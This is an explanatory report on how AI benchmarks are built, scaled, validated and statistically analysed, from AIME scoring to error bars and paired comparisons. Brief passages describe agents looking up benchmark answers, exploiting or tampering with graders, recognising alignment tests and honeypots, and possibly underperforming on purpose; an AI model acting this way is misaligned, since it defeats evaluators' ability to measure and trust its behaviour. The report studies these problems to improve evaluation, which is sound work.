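# Scalable and transparent evaluation of AI systems: what makes a test dependable across many models, and how openness about testing is measured

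## How an AI evaluation works and what it means to run one at scale

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI system, together with the procedure for running and scoring them. Most evaluations today test either language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text, or agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. An evaluation with a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule, made to be run on many models, is a benchmark. (Usage varies. Some organisations call each single test an evaluation, others keep that word for the whole exercise.)

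Companies choose between AI products partly on benchmark scores, developers cite them when they release a model, and governments weigh them when considering new rules. Few of the people who rely on these scores could rerun the tests themselves, so they depend on the evaluator having run them well and on being able to find out how it was done.

### One question from prompt to published score

An evaluation has five parts: items, a protocol, scoring, aggregation and a report. A question from a school mathematics contest can illustrate each one.

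Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a whole number from 0 to 999. The first problem of the 2025 contest (Art of Problem Solving, *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*) asks for the sum of all integer bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is greater than 9, it can only be 21 or 49, so the answer is 70. In a benchmark, this problem and its stored answer form one **item**.

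*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested about 50 language models on the 30 AIME problems of 2025. The **protocol** of an evaluation is the set of choices made in running it. In this one, the prompt asks the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box, using a formatting command that a program can find. Each model runs with the settings its provider recommends. It attempts each problem four times because its output varies from run to run, and each attempt is called a trial. Evaluators often also adjust prompts, tools and settings until a model shows the ability they want to measure, which is called elicitation. Balunovic and colleagues did no such tuning, to avoid fitting the protocol to the test.

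**Scoring** turns each response into a mark, and it can go wrong even when the answer is a whole number. The contest writes its answers with three digits, so the official answer is 070, and a program that compared characters would mark 70 as wrong. MathArena's parser converts the contents of the box into a mathematical expression and checks whether it equals the stored answer. A second language model, acting as a model judge, also compares the two answers, and a person inspects the response whenever the parser and judge disagree. These checks matter because, on a 30-problem test, one parsing error that recurs in all four trials moves the score by 3.3 points.

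**Aggregation** combines the marks. MathArena runs four trials on each of thirty problems, which gives 120 marks per model, and averages them. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 95.0%, or 114 correct out of 120. An evaluator could instead count a problem as solved if any trial succeeds, or only if all of them do, and get quite different scores from the same marks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so passes three in a row only about 42% of the time. The chance that it passes at least one of the three is 98%.

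The **report** presents the results to readers. MathArena gives GPT-5's result as 95.0 ± 3.9, and anyone can open the individual responses on its public leaderboard and check the grading. The leaderboard also flags models released after the contest, because their training data may include the problems or answers, which is called contamination. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, six months after the contest, so its score is flagged. Developers usually publish their own scores in a model report (also called a model card or system card), the document that accompanies a release.

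### Three lines of scale

Evaluations grow along three lines: more models, more tasks, and more repetition as the models change.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a command line, is an example of growth in the number of systems tested. When *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) collected the benchmark's results, the leaderboard held 101 agents, each with five attempts at each of 89 tasks, for a total of 44,945 attempts.

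HELM is the landmark in scaling evaluation to more tasks. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran it on 30 models and 42 scenarios, where a scenario is a use such as answering questions about news articles in English. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, and the original papers for two prominent models, T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no datasets in common. HELM raised the average coverage to 96.0%, using 17.4 million queries.

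The need to repeat evaluations is easy to overlook. Each new model has to go through every test, and old models sometimes have to be tested again. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged name without notice. Product teams also rerun tests that their agent already passes. Anthropic recommends keeping a suite of such tasks with a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop indicates that something has broken. Benchmarks also need new tasks because they eventually reach saturation, where the best models score too high to be told apart. Balunovic and colleagues left the Kangaroo mathematics contest out of MathArena for this reason.

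These quantities multiply. Take a fairly modest benchmark of 500 items, run on 20 models with 5 trials each, and suppose that a person needs two minutes to grade a response:

- 500 items × 20 models × 5 trials = 50,000 responses
- 50,000 responses × 2 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,670 hours

At forty hours a week, that is 42 weeks of work for one grader. A twenty-first model adds another 83 hours. Having two people grade each response, as MathArena does for written proofs, doubles the total. Even with one grader per response, repeating the evaluation every quarter would take more than three full-time graders. A program can check 50,000 boxed integers in minutes, so evaluations of this size almost always rely on automated scoring.

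Automation limits what an evaluator can ask. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain that automatic grading is hard because one idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models under test. Evaluators can restrict the form of the answer (multiple choice, a number in a box, code that has to pass tests), use a model judge, or pay people to grade the answers. MathArena pays people to grade proofs, but only for a few olympiads, which supply 12 of its 162 problems.

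The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance on automated evaluation in 2026. The guidance, *Best Practice*, warns that automation can pull evaluators towards what a machine can easily score and away from what they set out to learn. It advises them to treat automation as a design decision in its own right, and to check automated marks against human ones on a representative sample.

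### Shared harnesses and the move to agents

A harness is the software that sends items to a model, records its responses and scores them. For years most research teams wrote their own for each benchmark, which introduced small differences that nobody documented. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, began the LM Evaluation Harness in 2021 to give them a common one. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain it, take no position on which benchmarks matter, but they have firm views on how to run each one. Every task comes with a default configuration, and users can change the prompt by editing one line of a file. Researchers now commonly describe their method by naming the task and the version of the harness.

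For HELM, Liang and colleagues first mapped the uses and qualities one might want to test, then picked a subset and ran all the models on it with the same style of prompt. They measured seven qualities, including accuracy, toxicity and efficiency, and published every prompt and response.

The UK government's AI Security Institute released the third widely used harness, *Inspect*, in May 2024. It splits an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. For the AIME item, a row of the dataset holds the problem and its answer, 70, the solver calls the model once, and the scorer compares the model's answer with 70. Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can replace the solver with a full agent and leave the rest of the structure in place. By June 2026 the institute offered more than 200 ready-made evaluations with Inspect.

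Shared software has made evaluations easier to repeat, but the same test can still be run in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four public code libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It found four different prompt templates and default randomness settings ranging from 0 to 1.

Meanwhile, evaluations began to test agents. A question-answering test has a prompt, a response and a mark, whereas an agent works over many steps inside a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop, so the score reflects both the model and the scaffold. Each item in SWE-bench Verified is a real problem report from a software project, and the grader runs the project's own tests to check that the agent's fix works without breaking anything else. The agent's final message may not matter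 to the grade. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent announces a successful booking, and the grader has to check the database for the reservation.

Evaluators of agents therefore also need the transcript, the full record of what the model received, wrote and did on an item. Kapoor and colleagues searched transcripts and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also found that one scaffold had leaked test data, so they had to discard results they had already paid for.

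Testing agents is slow and expensive. A single agent benchmark can take weeks if its tasks are run one at a time. Kapoor and colleagues built a harness that spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines and finishes in hours. They used it for 21,730 attempts by 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. In 2022, HELM cost $38,001 for commercial models, plus about 19,500 hours of computing for open ones, and covered 17.4 million queries. By this rough comparison, similar money now buys several hundred times fewer results. Each result is also far longer. Kapoor and colleagues logged 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments), or about 115,000 per attempt. That is too much for a grader to read in two minutes, even though some of it is probably the same context sent again at each step.

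### Who runs evaluations and who relies on them

An evaluation is first-party when the model's developer runs it and third-party when someone independent of the developer does. Developers test throughout training and publish a selection of scores at release. Third parties include university groups like the one behind HELM, organisations like Epoch AI, and government bodies. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has recently begun evaluating models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Such a test, whose items or answers stay hidden from developers and the public, is called a held-out test.

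Developers have an interest in good results. Biderman and colleagues call evaluations advertisements as well as scorecards, and complain that the field lets developers "grade their own homework". Independent checks are often hard to arrange. If a developer never releases a model, the only scores are the ones it chooses to publish. Testing a model behind a paid interface costs money, and that cost falls hardest on independent researchers.

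Epoch AI ran the GPQA benchmark on models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most of its scores closely matched those the developers had reported. This suggests that developers generally don't inflate their scores on a simple, closely watched test. It provides little evidence about agent benchmarks, which have far more settings to adjust, and it can't show which unflattering results a developer left out.

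AI evaluation results are also used outside the research field. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency sought comments on draft guidance in early 2026 from business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators as well as evaluators. A single published score rarely serves both a buyer and an official worried about cyberattacks. The buyer wants to know how a system will do on their own work under ordinary conditions, while the official wants to know the most a model could do in skilled hands, which requires much more elicitation.

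### Robustness and transparency

"Robust", applied to an evaluation, stands for four properties:

- **Validity** is the degree to which the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score, for instance that 95% on the AIME reflects mathematical reasoning (the construct, or ability that the test is meant to measure) and not memory of the problems.
- **Precision** is how little the score would change if someone repeated the test.
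- **Comparability** means that a difference between two scores comes from the systems and not from the way evaluators ran them.
- **Dependable scoring** means that the marks agree with those a careful expert would give.

Transparency, which is separate from validity and precision, is how much people outside the evaluation can see of the test, the way it was run and the results. A held-out test can be valid and precise even if the public sees almost none of it, and publishing all of a benchmark's code and data doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. Epoch AI publishes the prompt, response and score for each question in its own runs. Readers can search those records for grading errors, but the records don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from GPQA Diamond having only 198 questions.

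## Validity: whether a test measures what its score is taken to show

The same benchmark score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. For example, GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity when readers extend the score to claims about logical reasoning.

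A test has **construct validity** to the extent that its scores reflect the ability its designers meant to measure. It has **external validity** to the extent that its results hold for other tasks, users and working conditions. A typing test measures typing speed directly, so its construct validity is high. It would still be a poor way to choose a secretary, because most of a secretary's work isn't typing.

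Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that cannot be observed directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues describe several of the checks psychologists use. A test has content validity if its items cover every important part of the ability. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they do not correlate with scores on tests of something else. It has predictive validity if its scores predict how the test-taker performs later.

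### From a benchmark score to a claim about work

Suppose that a model scores 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problem reports, and a company concludes that the model can fix bugs in the company's own code. The company is relying on five premises:

1. The marks are right: fixes that passed solve the problem, and fixes that failed don't.
2. The model earned its marks through the ability in question, by working out what was wrong with the code.
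3. The items are a fair sample of the bugs that call for this ability.
4. The job consists mostly of exercising this ability.
5. The model will behave at the company as it behaved in the test.

Each of these can fail. SWE-bench Verified has marking errors in both directions. A project's own tests may not cover unusual cases, so a wrong fix can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect for this reason. Other tests are too strict. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI analysis that found that many of the tasks models often fail have tests that reject working solutions.

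In its analysis, OpenAI also found that scores depended increasingly on how much of the benchmark's projects a model had seen in training, and less on its general coding ability. At the extreme, a model can recall a published fix, a problem known as contamination.

Unrepresentative samples can be hard to spot. Bean and colleagues point out that exams taken without calculators, such as the AIME, use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on the AIME may still make mistakes with larger numbers. Similarly, the bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source projects, and a company's private code may be quite different.

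The job itself usually requires more than the test does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would not accept roughly half of the test-passing fixes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. If the same held for the model in the example, its 90% score would fall to about 45%. That probably underestimates what the model could contribute, because a programmer whose fix is rejected normally gets comments and tries again, and METR's warning applies to agents without more elicitation or human feedback.

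Long jobs add another difficulty. If a project needs ten fixes in a row, each with a 90% chance of success, and nobody catches the failures, the whole project succeeds only 35% of the time.

The last premise, that the model will behave as it did in the test, can be false for ordinary reasons, such as the company using a weaker scaffold than the evaluator did or writing vaguer instructions. A newer concern is that the model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

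### What benchmark designers do about validity

Bean and colleagues reviewed how far designers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering the ability it was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

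| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Definition of the ability under test | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Exact matching of answers, for at least part of the score | 81.3% |
| Comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The figure for definitions is weaker than it looks, because nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned abilities whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the ability being tested combined several others, and a single score doesn't show which of them a model lacks. For convenience, 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their items from data that happened to be available, and another 27.0% took some of their items that way.

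These percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer. When two people independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But disagreement between reviewers could hardly explain the low figure of 16% for statistical testing, which is fairly easy to spot in a paper. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

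The review ends with eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability being tested, keep other abilities out of the score, choose representative items, state the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity.

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K. The benchmark uses newly written problems that people checked, and its paper reports results over several runs. The paper attributes the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues recommend assessing how much each contributes. Arithmetic slips also complicate the score, so a model could give its answer as an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and leave the scoring software to calculate it. The paper also lacks an error analysis, which is one of the more direct checks on validity.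 It would show whether wrong answers come from bad reasoning or whether many come from misread formatting instructions, in which case the score partly measures something other than reasoning.

### Faulty tasks and faulty marks in agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks can fail in more ways, because each task needs a working environment and the result may be an edited file or a changed database. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes the agent if and only if it completed the task.

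Zhu and colleagues turned these into a checklist, drawing on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The part on task validity has ten checks, such as whether old data is cleared between tasks and whether the agent can access the answers. The part on outcome validity covers the grader, with separate checks for text answers, code and changes to a database. The last part covers reporting. When they applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, they found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

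The clearest example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader checks whether the database ends up in the right state, which for an impossible request means unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so a do-nothing agent scores 38%, ahead of the 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

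This distorts the scores of working agents too. An agent that refuses every impossible request and completes half of the possible ones would score 69%. In the shop tasks, where only 6% of requests are impossible, the same agent would score 53%. Evaluators can easily expose this kind of flaw by running a do-nothing agent first and publishing its score next to the others.

Flaws in a test can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and part of it uses live websites. Changes to some of these sites after the benchmark's release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section and lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

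Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. For one type of attack, the grader gave a pass whenever a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run, and this flaw alone had inflated scores by 32.5 points.

A flaw in a benchmark doesn't always mean that past scores are wrong. Agents could have scored 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by tampering with the tests, but this doesn't show that any reported score was inflated. There is more direct evidence for KernelBench, which tests the writing of fast code for graphics chips. Zhu and colleagues re-examined code that another team had reported as correct and found the success rate overstated by 31 points.

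The gap between possible and actual exploits probably narrows as models improve, because more capable agents are better at finding whatever will earn a pass. Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up benchmark answers online. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break a board-game benchmark run by Epoch AI. A benchmark that gave sound results for weak models can therefore lose validity without anyone changing it. Evaluators can keep answers and grading code out of the agent's reach and look for odd patterns, such as an agent failing easy tasks but passing hard ones. They may also have to read transcripts, because an exploit that passes gets the same mark as a real solution.

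Few benchmark users have time for checks like these. Epoch AI has started doing some of them through its Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart announced in the same newsletter. The reviews audit benchmarks and classify them as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information. A benchmark in the last group might be sound, but an outsider can't confirm it.

### Saturation

A benchmark can pass every check on its tasks and scoring and still stop being useful for comparing the best models. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. They call it stagnated when the top models are bunched together well below that level.

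To measure this, they take the best score (s₁) and the fifth-best (s₅) and compare the gap between them with the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of items, n:

- uncertainty of the gap = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / uncertainty of the gap
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap between the best and fifth-best scores becomes small relative to the uncertainty. On a 400-item benchmark where those scores are 95% and 92%, the uncertainty is about 7.8 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which Akhtar and colleagues label high.

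They calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of them, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those 29.

The count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. An ordinary standard error would divide by n, the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. With the ordinary version, the index in the example falls from 0.86 to 0.05, and the benchmark moves from high to low saturation. In their own check, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same band after this change, although the ranking hardly changed (correlation 0.92). Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than their claim that about half are saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high even for a benchmark on which every model scores about 40%.

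Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference wasn't statistically significant on its own, but age still predicted saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the formula works, since more items mean less uncertainty. Open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones. The four benchmarks with secret test items did no better than public ones, but four is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

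When a valid benchmark is saturated, with scores clustered near the top, models have mastered the task, and a buyer who needs only that task can pick the cheapest model. But the scores can no longer support a claim that one of the top models is better than another.

### Longer tasks and harder judgments

The usual response to saturation is to build harder tests, and METR's work shows how this brings back problems of validity. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

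In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason is the human labor required. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work before any model attempts them.

The more basic reason is that much of the work in question has no answer key. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR did see progress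 on the design tasks, rating newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But verbal grades from a small group of experts are hard to turn into a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

New tasks can also change what a test measures. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it accepted a slight change in the quantity it was estimating to get a better set of tasks, and said the revision showed how much depends on defining which tasks the measure should cover.

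The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the measure works reasonably well for longer tasks.

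Its external validity is weaker. METR (2026) cautions that all of its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve working with other people. No one gives the AI feedback during a task, so it is unclear whether a horizon of several years would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with a manager's guidance or that it could do one alone.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmark results and performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times those in OpenAI's own data on real work and 41 times those in Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam used horizons estimated from another index of AI capability, and some of the gap may come from that conversion. The direction of the gap is more certain.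 Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's staff found its models weaker on tasks that employees had assigned than on METR's original, easily checked ones, though people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

### Models that recognise a test

Some evaluations are meant to measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. An alignment evaluation, for example, might check whether an agent breaks a rule when it could get away with it. The result is informative only if the agent would act the same way outside the test.

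Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart (METR, November 2026). The giveaway was often an environment that looked fake or a task that looked like a honeypot, a temptation planted by the evaluator.

A model that recognises a honeypot could behave well because it is being tested, and its good score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But this study concerns only whether models recognise tests, not whether they act on that recognition. A model that can tell an alignment test from a capability test also may not be able to tell a test from real use. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, an evaluator could run the same task with and without the clues that reveal it is a test and compare the results.

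Capability tests are less affected by a model knowing it is being tested. On a mathematics test, for example, it still has to solve the problems. However, a model could deliberately do badly and appear less capable than it is.

### The pull towards what a machine can score

Critics of automated evaluation argue that it favours abilities that a machine can score. Counts by Bean and colleagues are consistent with this. Exact matching was the only scoring method in 40.7% of benchmarks, and only 13.0% used human ratings for any part of the score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 studies, similarly criticises the field for concentrating on one-time tests of text-based models, although people increasingly use models that also handle other media and interact with people and other software.

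Neither finding proves that automation is to blame. Researchers also choose exact matching because it always gives the same answer the same mark, and human graders often don't.

The stronger version of the criticism is that automated benchmarks tend to sample the areas where models have improved most. Developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. This method works best where a program can check the result, and those areas are also the easiest to test automatically. A reader who generalises from these benchmarks to work that depends on judgment will probably overestimate the models, even if every answer is marked correctly.

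Defenders can reply that an automated test can serve as a screen, with people reviewing a sample of what passes. Suppose agents write 1,000 bug fixes and 600 pass the project's tests. Maintainers can set aside the 400 failures and review a random 100 of the passes. If they would accept 50 of those, about 300 of the original fixes are good enough to use. The published result would then rest on human judgment, and maintainers would have reviewed 100 fixes instead of 1,000.

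This works only if the screen rarely rejects good work. The overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and the broken websites in OSWorld show that it sometimes does, so reviewers should also look at a sample of the failures. The reply also assumes that a program has something to check. A bug fix must at least run, but there is no comparable minimum for a new research direction or the design of an evaluation, and METR's staff had to judge the designs themselves.

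## Precision: how much a score would change if the test were repeated

Even a test that measures the right ability will give a slightly different score each time it is repeated. If an evaluator gives a model the same 500 items again, the model will answer some of them differently. If the evaluator writes 500 new items of the same kind, they will be slightly easier or harder overall than the old ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between answers to the same item prediction noise and the variation from the choice of items data noise. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

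Rerunning a test on the same questions can reveal only prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. In an example from Wang, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. A rerun would reproduce the two-question lead. But with a new set of 100 questions, each model's total would typically shift by about five, so the lead is weak evidence that the second model is better.

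### The standard error of a score

The standard error estimates how far a score typically lies from the one that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. For items marked right or wrong, it is

standard error = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. The variance of a single mark is p(1 − p), and averaging n independent marks divides it by n. For a model that scores 80% on 500 items:

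- 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- 0.16 / 500 = 0.00032
- √0.00032 = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here gives a range of 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving its width requires four times as many items. A score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond and 7.3 points on the 30 problems of the AIME.

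In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic brought these methods together for language models. He treats a test's items as a random draw from a large, unseen population of similar items. Few benchmarks are built that way, since designers often reuse whatever data is at hand, and the standard error doesn't account for a lopsided selection.

It also leaves out error introduced by the grader. Messing found that standard errors from typical pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

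### More trials per item

Repeated trials average out prediction noise and leave data noise as it was. Miller works through a benchmark on which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Data noise then contributes 1/12 to the variance of a mark and prediction noise 1/6. With K trials per item:

variance of the score = (1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n

| Trials per item | Standard error on 500 items |
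|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 1.6 points |
| 6 | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 1.3 points |

Four trials on each of 500 items take 2,000 attempts. Using those attempts on 2,000 different items would lower the standard error to 1.1 points, so new items are the better choice if the evaluator can get them.

A common mistake is to count each trial as a separate item. MathArena reports GPT-5's score on the AIME as 95.0 ± 3.9, which is the interval the formula gives for 120 independent trials, but the trials were four attempts at each of 30 problems. This interval is too narrow for estimating GPT-5's score on contest problems in general, and the right one could be almost twice as wide. If the estimate is only meant to cover those 30 problems, the interval is if anything too wide.

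Agents' scores vary considerably between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They ran each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a two- or three-point gain over an agent's predecessor in a single run may be due to chance. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis found that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

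The spread between runs still understates the uncertainty. One of these agents, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run at that score. About half of the total variance here is data noise, which no number of reruns would reveal.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to remove prediction noise. Bjarnason and colleagues still saw variation at temperature zero, because the software and hardware that run a model introduce small differences. The setting can also change what the evaluator is measuring. On a second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0. Miller shows that it can also increase data noise, which further trials cannot reduce. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, a model that would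 be right 60% of the time on an item becomes right every time, and one that would be right 40% of the time becomes wrong every time, which triples the data noise.

### Items that come in groups

The formula assumes that items are independent, but often they aren't. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, or 2,500 items in total. A model that misunderstands a problem in English will probably fail it in German too, so the 2,500 items provide less information than 2,500 unrelated ones would.

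A clustered standard error accounts for related marks on items in the same group. For each pair of items in a group, the evaluator multiplies the two marks' deviations from the average score, then adds up these products across all groups. The evaluator doubles the sum, divides it by the square of the number of items, and adds the square of the ordinary standard error. The clustered standard error is the square root of this total. If a model tends to pass or fail all the items in a group together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

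Using Anthropic models, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34, which is roughly the precision that 1,000 unrelated questions would give. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it rose only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51.

### Two models on the same items

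Most readers want to know whether one model is better than another. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77% on the same 500 items. If the evaluator has only the two averages, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. This comes to 2.6 points, so the 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

A paired comparison looks at the items one by one. Say that both models solve 370 items, both fail 85, only A solves 30, and only B solves 15. The 455 items on which they agree cancel out, and the lead rests on the other 45:

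- variance of the difference per item = 45/500 − 0.03² = 0.089
- standard error = √(0.089 / 500) = 0.013, or 1.3 points

The 95% interval for A's lead now runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so A is probably the better model. This gain in precision depends on the two models tending to fail the same items. If A had solved 75 items that B missed, and B had solved 60 that A missed, the lead would still be 3 points, but its standard error would be 2.3.

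Pairing works especially well together with repeated trials. Wang calculated the smallest difference that would be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one trial | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over many trials | 8 points |
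| Paired, one trial | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many trials | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing requires both models' marks on every item, which developers often don't publish. For readers without them, Wang gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one trial per item, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. At 80% on 500 items, a lead should therefore be at least 3.5 points to be relied on. The paired standard error in the worked example is smaller than this rule predicts because the models get the same items right or wrong unusually often.

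Leaderboards also compare many pairs of models, so some differences will appear by chance. Six models make 15 pairs, and a 5% false-alarm rate for each pair would produce about 0.75 false alarms on average even if all six models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to any number of models. In a test of six models on 1,497 questions, claims that one model ranked above another held up only when the analysis combined pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons.

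### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Data noise matters when someone uses a score to predict performance on tasks outside the benchmark, as a buyer usually wants to do. It doesn't matter to a team rerunning a suite of tasks that its product must handle, because the team cares only about those tasks.

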